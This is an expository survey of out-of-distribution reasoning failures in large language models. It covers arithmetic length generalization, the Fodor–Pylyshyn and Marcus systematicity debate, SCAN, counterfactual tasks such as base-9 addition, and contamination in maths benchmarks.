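# Out-of-distribution reasoning failures in large language models, and what frontier developers say about them

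## What "out of distribution" means for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. It learns to do this from examples, and the range and frequency of those examples across all stages of training make up its training distribution. A problem is out of distribution (OOD) for the model when problems of that kind are rare or absent in the training distribution.

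The term "out of distribution" comes from statistics and machine learning, where the standard guarantees of good performance cover only new examples from the same source as the training examples. Examples from other sources are out of distribution. A model may still work on them, but language models often do worse. Critics call this a central limitation, and some add that the leading developers admit it. Both claims depend on what counts as out of distribution, which is hard to define for a model whose training text includes a large share of the public web.

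### Each stage of training has its own data

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model predicts the next token of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of these stages, because the Allen Institute for AI released all the data behind its Olmo 3 models. The models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens to prepare them for long documents.

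After pretraining comes fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce sample answers to sample requests, and in preference tuning it learns to favour the better of two answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and the training procedure makes the successful ones more probable. When an automatic check determines success, for instance by comparing a final number with the known result, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Together, these post-training stages used 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), less than one per cent of the pretraining total. Post-training has a larger effect than that share suggests, and does much to establish the habit of writing a chain of thought, the intermediate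 steps before an answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, describe each stage as an attempt to match a target distribution. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning the target is a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward r, it is

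π⁺(y | x) = r(x, y) · π(y | x) / ρ(x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to problem x, and ρ(x) is its probability of answering correctly. The target, in other words, consists of the model's own correct answers, in the proportions in which it already produces them. The developer picks the problems, the model supplies the solutions, and in practice the target drifts as training goes on.

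A finished model's training distribution therefore spans several stages of training, and a problem can be rare in one stage and common in another. Sums in base 9 are scarce on the web, but millions of them are easy to generate and check. A developer could add them to the reinforcement-learning stage, which would bring them inside the distribution without outsiders noticing.

### One sum, asked four ways

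Suppose that a model f answers a problem x whose correct answer is y, and that the loss ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error under the training distribution P is

R(P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The expected error under a test distribution Q, R(Q), is the same average with the pairs drawn from Q. An OOD failure occurs when R(Q) is well above R(P) because Q gives weight to problems that are rare under P. Both R(P) and R(Q) count one answer per problem, which is stricter than pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

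*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers, factors each distribution as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) describes which problems appear and p(y | x) describes which answer is right for each. Covariate shift changes only p(x), so the problems are different but the way to answer them correctly is the same. Label shift changes only p(y | x), so the same problem can have a different right answer. Full shift changes both. Greater length and new combinations of skills are usually covariate shifts, though researchers tend to study them separately.

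Take a model that developers have trained on sums of numbers with up to five digits.

| Test problem | Correct answer | Difference from training |
|---|---|---|
| 34,825 + 6,071, a pair absent from the training data | 40,896 | None in distribution |
| 34,825,117 + 60,714,902 | 95,540,019 | Greater length |
| 34,825 + 6,071 in base 9 | 42,006 | A changed rule |
| A depot holds 34,825 crates and receives 6,071 more. How many does it hold? | 40,896 | A new combination of skills |

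Only the first two rows correspond directly to an experiment. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the network design behind most current language models) on sums of this size. They drew the first number from a fixed set of 5,000 values, so at most one in twenty possible pairs could occur in training. Every model still scored 100% on random sums of the trained length, which shows that a problem can be unseen and still be well within the distribution. A sum such as 99,999 + 1 is less clearly within it, because it forces a carry in every column and random sampling seldom produces such sums, making it an example of covariate shift with no change of length.

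On longer sums, accuracy depended on how the model encoded position. Jelassi and colleagues tested at six, ten, fifteen and twenty digits. Models with absolute position embeddings, which tag each digit with its place in the sequence, reached at most 3.1% at six digits and 0% beyond. Their explanation is that such a model must learn the rules of addition separately for each place, and training did not cover the sixth. Models with relative embeddings, which encode the distance between symbols, reached up to 99.9% at ten digits and 98.3% at fifteen, but no more than 21.3% at twenty. Both kinds of model had the same training data and faced the same shift. Calling an eight-digit sum OOD describes its relation to the training data and does not by itself predict failure.

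Unlike a full language model, these models cannot attempt the base-9 sum, because their fifteen-symbol vocabulary has no way to state a base. If the prompt omitted the base, 34,825 + 6,071 would have two correct answers, with no way to tell which one the model should give. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* points out that adding an indicator to the input, here the words "in base 9", turns label shift into covariate shift. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built their tests in *Reasoning or Reciting?* on this idea. They treat a task as a function whose output depends on the problem and a set of background conditions. They state the altered conditions in the prompt and leave the general procedure (add the columns, carry when a column is full) unchanged.

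The crate problem requires compositional generalization, which means solving a problem that combines skills that appeared only separately in training. Here the skills are picking quantities out of a story and adding them. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports a single trial of the same sum with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, through the ChatGPT interface. Given a sentence that concealed 34825 + 6071, o3 correctly identified the task as addition but answered 9496. One trial shows only that the error can happen.

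### Why "outside" is a matter of degree

*LUNA* (2023) gives the standard rule for sorting inputs: x is in distribution if its probability under the training data is at least some threshold λ, and out of distribution if it is lower. Choosing λ and estimating the probability are both hard for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose developers pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Wu and colleagues concede that base-9 addition is not new and that they cannot guarantee its absence from pretraining text. Eight-digit sums surely occur somewhere in that text too, but Jelassi and colleagues observe that integers of 15 digits or more almost never appear in print.

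The more useful notion is coverage, which is how densely the training data represent the problems, rules and combinations that a test requires. Where coverage is thin, training barely constrains what a model does. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show this with a toy language in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equal run of b's. No legal string begins "abaa", so the training loss is the same whatever a model writes after it. Their transformer still made the numbers of a's and b's equal in 43.7% of its completions of such illegal openings. Two other models, trained with additional helpful or misleading examples, reached the same test loss but behaved very differently on those openings. *Position* also proves that when prompts are very rare rather than impossible, two models can have almost the same average loss even though only one learns from examples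 in a prompt.

Chance also affects how well a model performs out of distribution. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports ten training runs on addition that all ended with training loss close to zero but performed very differently on longer sums.

Outsiders cannot measure coverage for the most capable commercial models. OpenAI's public summary of GPT-5.5's training content names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and otherwise lists broad categories such as reference materials and source code. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the term "assumed shift" for cases where a study claims to test generalization but nobody has checked that the test differs from the training data, often because nobody could.

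The same secrecy hides contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training data. Contamination makes a model look better at unfamiliar problems than it is, and it can also mislead research on training methods. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when midtraining data contain the evaluation, rewards unrelated to correctness can work as well as rewards for correct answers.

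### Tests that stand in for the missing data

Researchers who cannot inspect the data fall back on substitutes, each of which leaves something open.

Testing with altered problems requires the least information. The experimenter takes a task on which a model does well, changes the wording, the numbers or a rule, and compares scores. A lower score on the altered version indicates that the original score depended on something specific to the familiar version. It does not show that the altered version was absent from training, and the change may have made the task harder. Wu and colleagues chose bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 partly to keep the difficulty close to that of base 10. They also asked models for the next integer after a given one, to distinguish models that misread the instruction from those that understood it but still added wrongly.

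Problems written after a model's training cutoff cannot appear word for word in its training data, but they can still closely resemble older ones, and two sets of problems seldom match in difficulty. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 52.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, and 39.0% on the 2025 AIME, each with a margin of about six points. Leaked 2024 problems or a harder 2025 exam could explain the gap, and noise may account for some of it. New problems also soon become available as training data for later models. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) says it collected web data from March 2024 to July 2026, so a problem posted online in spring 2026 can no longer be assumed to be new to the model.

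Private test sets stay useful longer than public ones because their organisers keep the problems off the web, which guards against copied answers. The problems may still be close to the training distribution, since a developer who knows the format from public samples can generate thousands of similar problems and train on those. Outside readers also have to trust the organisers' description of the hidden problems.

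The cleanest evidence comes from models that researchers train from scratch on known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) takes this approach because true OOD data are hard to define for a heavily pretrained model. It studies a model trained only on TinyStories, a corpus of short stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no misspellings. The researchers then misspell a chosen percentage of the words to control the size of the shift. With designs like this, researchers can tell what caused a failure. However, a small model trained on narrow data may fail where a large one would not, and retraining a large model on several versions of its data costs too much for most groups. Fully open models offer a compromise. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses the OLMo and Apertus families because their training data are known and their developers released checkpoints after each stage of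 post-training.

### Failures that look the same

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. That scope is sensible for a survey, but it includes many errors unrelated to distribution.

A model trained on thousands of olympiad problems may still fail a new one because the problem is hard, not because it is unfamiliar. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the length of a problem from the complexity of its solution, meaning the number of steps or the amount of structure that the shortest adequate solution needs. A long string of identical letters is trivial, while a three-line logic puzzle may need deep inference. A fair OOD test therefore compares familiar and unfamiliar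 problems whose solutions are about equally complex.

Accuracy can fall on longer problems even when every step is familiar, because a small chance of error at each step compounds. The shape of the decline helps to distinguish this effect from a failure to handle unfamiliar lengths. Compounding errors produce a gradual decline that starts inside the trained range. The absolute-position models of Jelassi and colleagues instead went from 100% at five digits to about 3% at six, a drop that no constant error rate per digit would produce. *CogniLoad* (2025) also helps separate the two causes, using a benchmark that varies length and intrinsic difficulty independently.

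A missing fact is easier to detect. A model that cannot add a gross to 34,825 may only lack the fact that a gross is 144. If it answers 34,969 once the prompt includes that fact, it could already do the addition.

### The objection that the term is elastic

A sceptic can object that "out of distribution" explains any result after the fact. If a model fails, one can say that the problem was outside its training data, and if it succeeds, that the data included something similar. When the training data is closed, nobody can contradict either claim. The term also doesn't specify how far outside the data a problem lies, which could range from a slightly longer sum to every intellectual task that people perform and models do not.

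The objection is right about much casual use of the term and some careful work. Samiei and colleagues argue that more training data alone cannot ensure generalization to more complex problems, since one can always devise a test problem more complex than any in the training set. This is true of any finite dataset, but it is a weak criticism of a particular model unless someone states how complex the training solutions were and how far the test exceeds them, because every finite system, including a person working with pencil and paper, fails at some level of complexity.

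A researcher can test the claim by committing in advance to a measure of coverage, a test distribution and an expected drop in performance, and by agreeing to count success as evidence against the claim. The problems must also be matched for difficulty, length and required facts. Researchers who control the training data can run a stronger test by adding coverage and seeing whether the failure goes away. Jelassi and colleagues did this for multiplication. Models trained to multiply five-digit by three-digit numbers failed on longer numbers, even with relative position embeddings. Replacing 50 of the 5,000 training examples with long ones was enough for the models to handle 35-digit numbers. If so little data can fix a failure, poor coverage is in large part the cause, although the architecture may still determine how much data the fix takes.

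Nobody outside the company can run that experiment on a closed model, but a weaker one is possible. Wu and colleagues included bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, as well as the rarer 9 and 11. If coverage drives the errors, accuracy should rise with how often each base appears in public text, after controlling for difficulty. If accuracy depends only on difficulty, the OOD explanation fails for that task.

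## Tests of rule learning in neural networks before chatbots, 1988–2022

Researchers argued about how neural networks handle unfamiliar inputs long before large language models existed. The argument began in psychology, over whether a network could model the human mind. People seem to learn rules that they can apply to anything, including words they have never heard. Critics argued that neural networks learn only patterns among their training examples.

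### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematic thought

In the 1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, the view that the mind works as a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The older "classical" view treated thinking as operations on symbols, like those of a computer program. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the classical view by pointing out that mental abilities come in groups, a property they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog.

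On the classical view, a mind can think both thoughts because they have the same parts in a different arrangement, and the mind has those parts and the rule for arranging them. A network can be connected so that it handles both thoughts or only one, so being a network does not explain why human minds handle both. A network that passes a test of systematicity therefore does not by itself refute the argument, which is about explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn also accepted that the brain might be a network that implements a symbol system. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If they cannot explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a symbol system out of units, they have no alternative to the classical view.

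Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists already used structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Others built networks meant to meet the challenge, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether the networks succeeded.

### Marcus's training space

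Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made the dispute more precise by specifying which inputs a network should fail on. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he treated every input as a list of features, each with two possible values. An input is inside the training space if each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside if any value did not. This boundary is sharp, whereas thin coverage is a matter of degree. Where the boundary falls depends on how the experimenter encodes the inputs.

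In his main experiment, Marcus trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. The network had ten input units, ten output units and ten "hidden" units between them. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers, it learned to copy them. He then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so every odd number was outside the training space. The network now copied the first nine digits of an odd number but put a 0 at the end. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples did not help.

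The failure follows from back-propagation, the standard method for training networks. After each example, the method changes the weight w of the connection from a unit to an output unit by

Δw = η · (t − o) · o · (1 − o) · a,

where η is the learning rate, t the target for the output unit, o its actual output and a the activity of the sending unit. The same factor a governs connections that leave the input units. The last input digit was 0 throughout training, so its connections never changed. The formula also has no term for any other output unit, so nothing that the first nine learned about copying carried over to the tenth. The only target that the tenth unit ever had was 0. The absolute-position models of Jelassi and colleagues, which had to learn addition separately for each digit place, failed at six digits for a similar reason.

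Marcus found the same limit in a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and predicts the next word. He trained one on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". It never predicted "blicket". In some runs it predicted "rose" or "tulip", and in others it did not strongly predict any word.

People have far more experience than these small networks, but Marcus argued that more examples of the same kind would not help the networks, since one trained on 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. Training on a related task did not help either. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the chapter *Relations between Variables* describes a network that had to either copy a four-digit binary number or invert it, depending on an extra input. Marcus trained it to invert all sixteen numbers but to copy only the even ones. Although it had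 often seen a final 1 while inverting, it could not copy 1111 because it had never seen a final 1 while copying.

Marcus accepted that ending every answer in 0 is a reasonable inference from data in which every answer ends in 0, but he argued that people infer something else. His 1998 evidence for this on the copying task was informal, but the book adds an experiment with seven-month-old infants. After hearing two minutes of made-up sentences with one pattern, such as "ga na ga", the infants looked longer at lights that accompanied new words in a different pattern. This is good evidence that infants generalize to new words, but it does not show that they use explicit rules to do so. The book also describes tasks in which people generalize poorly. For instance, adults who adjusted their pointing in response to false feedback adjusted it less the farther the target was from the practised spot.

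Marcus accepted that some networks can succeed. A network that represents a whole number by the activity of a single unit can copy any number, because one connection with a weight of 1 passes the number on unchanged. He regarded such a network as an implementation of a rule, which is one of the two options in Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. His proof covers networks whose connections learn independently of one another. Transformers use the same weights at every position and can draw directly on earlier words in the prompt, so the proof does not apply to them as it stands. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus nevertheless presents his criticism of language models as the argument he has made since 1998.

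### SCAN, a miniature language of commands

By 2017 recurrent networks were translating between languages well enough to make the old criticism look out of date. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested such networks on SCAN, an artificial language of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. The network has to turn each command into a sequence drawn from six actions. Consider the command

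jump around left after jump twice.

"Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. "Around left" means turning left and performing the action, four times over. "After" reverses the order of the two halves, so the correct output is

JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

In the hardest test, the training data included "jump" only as a command on its own. "Twice", "around left" and "after" appeared many times, but only with other verbs such as "walk" and "run". To carry out a command such as "jump twice", a network had to use "jump" in patterns it had learned with other verbs.

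Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs and trained each five times. The table gives the average score of the best design on each test.

| Test | Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 80% of all commands | The remaining 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | All that need up to 22 actions | All that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, plus all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
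| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, plus all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

On the random test, where the test commands resembled the training commands, the networks needed little training data. One design scored about 5% after training on 1% of the commands, 54% after 2% and 93% after 4%.

On the length test, the networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the output to the correct length, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but accuracy still fell from 96% on the shortest test sequences to 23% on the longest. Small errors that compound over a long answer could explain some of that decline, but they do not easily explain why one network design's accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions when the length was not forced. That design succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words, the same length as the commands that had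 produced the longest outputs in training.

The gap between "turn left" and "jump" is more informative, because a person would find the two tests equally easy. The networks had seen the action LTURN in many contexts, since it also appears in the output for commands such as "walk left", but they had seen JUMP only as the answer to "jump". Even the success with "turn left" was odd, because in a typical run a network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

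One could object that nothing in the training data showed that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Lake and Baroni tested this by adding longer commands with "jump" to the training data. The network scored 38.3% on the remaining commands when eight were added, 77.8% with sixteen and 88.4% with thirty-two. Most of the failure was therefore due to thin coverage and could be fixed with a modest amount of data. Lake and Baroni complained that a network should not need thirty-two examples of a rule it has already seen applied to other verbs. They also observed that the training and test commands would look much alike to a system that had learned the rules, so how far a test lies from the training data depends partly on what the learner has learned from that data.

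*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up from the same group, tested networks on new arrangements of words they had already seen in combination, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), an experimental study that summarizes the SCAN work as background, the networks generalized considerably better on this test but still did not learn the rules. The same summary reports that convolutional networks, a different design, did better than recurrent ones in a later test, though their errors followed no clear rule either. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalization. All these scores come from small networks that learned SCAN from scratch, so they are weak evidence about a model already trained on much of the web.

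### Scale, prompts and written-out steps

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was such a model, with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Users could give it a new task without changing the weights by few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt for the model to continue. This looked like the ability that Marcus, and later Lake and Baroni, had found missing, because the model could use a made-up word in a sentence after seeing it once in the prompt. Larger models also made better use of such examples, and many researchers expected further growth to remove the remaining failures.

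This hope had a plausible basis. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that networks can combine familiar rules in new ways when they learn from examples in the prompt, even where ordinary training of the weights does not produce that skill. It is less clear why training a model to predict the next word should lead to this ability. One suggestion is that a model predicts some training text better if it combines ideas that the text has just introduced.

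*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil et al., 2022) directly tested whether models had learned a rule by training and prompting them on short problems, then giving them longer ones. Some of the models wrote out their steps on a "scratchpad", an early form of chain of thought. To add 34,825 and 6,071, a model might write 5 + 1 = 6, then 2 + 7 = 9, and so on through the columns, noting each carry. A model that has learned this procedure can, in principle, repeat it for any number of columns.

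Fine-tuning did not teach models of up to at least 100 billion parameters to reliably solve problems longer than those in training, with or without a scratchpad, where the model writes out its intermediate steps. The models learned shortcuts that worked only at the training lengths. They did much better on longer problems when the prompt included a few examples with the steps written out. Anil and colleagues concluded that pretrained models prompted this way could extend the pattern to arbitrary lengths, though experiments can test only a finite range. Fine-tuning the models further on the same task gave mixed results.

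These findings suggest that scale alone would not solve the problem, but also that the architecture alone was not to blame, since the same kind of model did much better when it learned the procedure from the prompt. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) later offered a more specific explanation. Using a scratchpad amounts to copying a text repeatedly with a small change each time, so a model that cannot copy long texts reliably will also fail at long calculations.

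### Practice on invented grammars

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to the question with a different training method, which they call meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a standard transformer with only about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each task, the network saw made-up instructions with their answers and had to work out the answers to new instructions. Because a word's meaning changed from task to task, the network couldn't memorize it and had to learn to infer meanings from examples and combine them.

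They then compared the network with 25 people on a grammar that was not among the training tasks. "Dax" stood for a red circle and "lug" for a blue one, "fep" meant repeating the previous colour three times, and "kiki" meant swapping what came before it with what came after. "Dax fep kiki lug" is therefore blue, red, red, red. People gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. The network scored 82.4% and 77.8% when its answers were sampled at random from its probabilities. The network from the best of ten training runs made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer.

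The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, but Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in its training at roughly the human rate, so its accuracy on a new grammar is the stronger result. On SCAN's "jump" test, a version of the method had an error rate of 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training.

Lake and Baroni present this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and it shows that a standard network can behave systematically without built-in symbolic machinery. It also counts against Marcus's 1998 conclusion that only a system with innate machinery for handling symbols could extend rules to arbitrary new cases. However, it supports much of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about explanation, because Lake and Baroni themselves attribute the systematicity to the training data rather than the architecture, and the two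 SCAN scores show that the same architecture can be systematic or not. Matching human behaviour also doesn't reveal whether the trained network has learned to implement rules internally. If it has, Marcus would count that in his favour.

Lake and Baroni concede more to Marcus on the limits of generalization. Their network cannot produce an output symbol outside its fixed vocabulary. It failed on every item of SCAN's length test, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark, COGS. They conclude that their method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the test items do not resemble the examples given with that task. The method does not by itself extend to unfamiliar kinds of task. Marcus's limit still holds in a much looser form, because the network can handle unfamiliar inputs, but only within familiar kinds of task.

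They wrote that, based on preliminary experiments, systematicity was still "a challenge, or at the very least an open question" for GPT-4, then the leading model. Devitt put it more bluntly in the university's press release, writing that both people and the small network had outperformed GPT-4 on the task. In the same release, Baroni said that models such as ChatGPT still struggled to combine concepts in new ways, "though they have gotten better in recent years".

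## Familiar problems with altered wording, numbers or rules, 2023–2024

GPT-4 struggled with an invented grammar but did well on programming exercises, school mathematics and professional exams. The web has a lot of text about all three, so a good score could reflect a general method, recall of similar problems, or both. From 2023, several research groups tried to distinguish these explanations by changing the wording, the numbers or a rule in problems that models solved easily, while trying to keep the structure and difficulty the same.

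A drop in score is an estimate of R(Q) − R(P), the extra error on unfamiliar problems, if the new version is no harder than the original and the drop is too large to be due to chance. Song and colleagues classify these drops as robustness failures, meaning that a model does adequately on one version of a task but is unreliable on minor variations of it.

### The same task under a different rule

Wu and colleagues gave eleven tasks to GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2. Each task came in its usual form and in a "counterfactual" form with one condition changed. In base 9, for example, 34 + 28 is 63, because 4 + 8 makes one nine with three left over. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores when it was told to think step by step, including those on easier questions that checked whether it had understood the change.

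| Task | Changed condition | Usual form | Changed form | Easier check question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Give the output of a Python program | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | One of the four matching rules inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
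| Judge whether premises entail a conclusion | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The chess result is the hardest to explain as a misreading. GPT-4 always gave the correct new starting squares for the knights and bishops, yet it judged legality barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The evidence from the weaker models is less clear, since Claude failed more than half of the check questions in base 9 and may often have ignored the instruction.

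Scores were also higher in the more commonly used bases. Without the instruction to think step by step, all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9, although the two involve almost exactly the same work. With the instruction, it scored 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9, so the gap narrowed partly because writing out the steps made GPT-4 worse in base 8.

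Other tasks showed the same pattern. When models had to place objects on a map, swapping north and south usually hurt performance less than other changes, and PaLM 2 did better with them swapped (95% against 84%). Wu and colleagues suggest that it had seen a lot of plotting code in which the vertical axis points down. On guitar chords, GPT-4 did better with "drop D", which guitarists often use, than with the other altered tunings.

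The probability of the answer can matter as well as that of the task. McCoy and colleagues (2023) studied both, by comparing models' accuracy with how probable the task and the correct answer are. The reason to expect an effect is that a model that predicts text estimates the probability of an answer y given a problem x, which by Bayes' rule is

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) · P(y).

If a model has learned poorly how the input x determines the answer y, its output depends more on P(y), the probability of the answer as a piece of text. For example, a model decoding a cipher might write "the cat sat on the mat" when the message ends in "map".

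Wu and colleagues found a similar bias in their logic task, even before they altered the premises. All four models tended to be more accurate when the correct verdict on a conclusion matched the model's beliefs about the real world, and less accurate when more of the premises were false or uncertain. An argument's validity does not depend on whether its premises are true, so neither factor should have mattered. But people also reason less well about unfamiliar or implausible content, so this is a poor example of a failure peculiar to language models.

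### Is base 9 harder, and would people do better?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not match difficulty perfectly. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. The mismatch is larger in one of their music tasks, which asks for a particular note of a famous tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the familiar key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. GPT-4's drop on that task, from 64.3% to 44.9%, may therefore reflect extra work. This objection is weak for bases 8 and 9, where the difficulty is very similar but the scores are very different.

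The researchers also tested longer sums. From two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They read the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorization, since a memorized answer takes no more work when the problem grows. However, errors that compound across columns would also produce a steeper decline in base 9. If GPT-4 had the same chance of error in every column, its two-digit score in base 9 would predict about 15% on four-digit sums, close to its actual score. The same calculation for base 16 predicts 55%, but GPT-4 scored only 9.1%, so compounding does not fully explain the declines.

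Another objection is that people would also do worse in base 9. Wu and colleagues reply with a hypothesis that people may slip when short of time but can get the answer right if they are able to think and revise. If so, the size of the initial drop in accuracy matters less than whether it shrinks when the solver gets more help or time.

Worked examples in the prompt considerably narrowed the gap between GPT-4's accuracy at two-digit addition in base 9 and in base 10. One example raised its base-9 accuracy from 38.6% to 48.1%, four raised it to 79.7% and sixteen to 88.4%. There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so sixteen examples cannot have supplied many of the answers. GPT-4 must already have had most of a general procedure for addition, which it applied unreliably in an unfamiliar base. But the improvement was levelling off by sixteen examples, and accuracy was still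 below the 99.9% GPT-4 achieved in base 10.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Models that did better on the usual tasks mostly did better on the altered ones too, which would be surprising if the usual scores came from memory alone. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current ones. A systematic retest of 50 old findings of this kind came only in 2026.

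### The dispute over multiplication

Multiplication has fixed rules and a single correct answer, and adding digits makes it harder. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) analysed multiplication and logic puzzles as computation graphs, in which each point is an intermediate result and arrows connect it to the results it depends on. Multiplying 34 by 28, for instance, requires the four products 4 × 8, 3 × 8, 4 × 2 and 3 × 2, which are then used in the sums that give 952. Multiplying two n-digit numbers requires n² such products, plus carries and additions.

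The graph helps separate two explanations of failure. A model might follow the whole procedure but fail because errors compound, or it might have no general procedure and succeed only where parts of the graph resemble calculations from its training data. Measuring only accuracy at each length may not distinguish the two.

In October 2023, a user of X told Marcus that transformers can multiply, citing the paper *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*. The paper describes MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records with the calculations broken into steps. *"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM* (Marcus, 2023) praised the experiment but argued that it showed the opposite of the paper's title. MathGLM scored 85.16% on five-digit multiplication, far above ChatGPT's 5.43%, but a calculator would score 100%. A version with a quarter of the parameters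 scored 83.45%, only 1.71 percentage points lower.

Marcus put most weight on the steady fall in MathGLM's accuracy as numbers got longer and training data sparser. He concluded that the model generalized by similarity to its training examples and never learned the algorithm. In his view, language models alone could not be trusted even with plentiful, directly relevant data, though a hybrid of a language model and some other system might work.

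The scores show that MathGLM was unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that it had learned no algorithm. Multiplying two five-digit numbers requires 25 single-digit products. If errors in these were independent and nothing else went wrong, a model that got each product right 99.4% of the time would score about 85% overall, and its accuracy would fall steadily as the numbers grew. Showing that similarity to the training data matters would require comparing problems of the same length that are closer to or farther from that data.

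Marcus's subtitle also claims that the problem persists "no matter how much data" a model has, but one experiment cannot establish that. Jelassi and colleagues found that small transformers learned to multiply long numbers by three-digit ones once their training included a few long examples, so the quantity of data may matter less than whether it includes some longer problems.

### New versions of school mathematics problems

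Critics can always object that a changed rule is harder than the original. Other researchers kept the rules and rewrote the problems. Many started from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of early 2024, both scored 95% on it. Because the problems are public, nobody could be sure how much of that score came from contamination.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems to compare with GSM8K. Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) instead turned GSM8K problems into templates that can generate many versions of each. The two designs have different weaknesses. New problems may be easier or harder than the originals. Templates keep the story the same, so a model that has memorized the original may still benefit from recognizing the story. Larger numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

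Both designs also have to deal with sampling noise. If a model has a true accuracy p and answers n independent problems, its score has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error on 100 problems is three percentage points, so its score will often land between 84% and 96%. A drop of two or three points on a new set of that size is no evidence of memorization. A consistent drop across many sets or many models would be more convincing.

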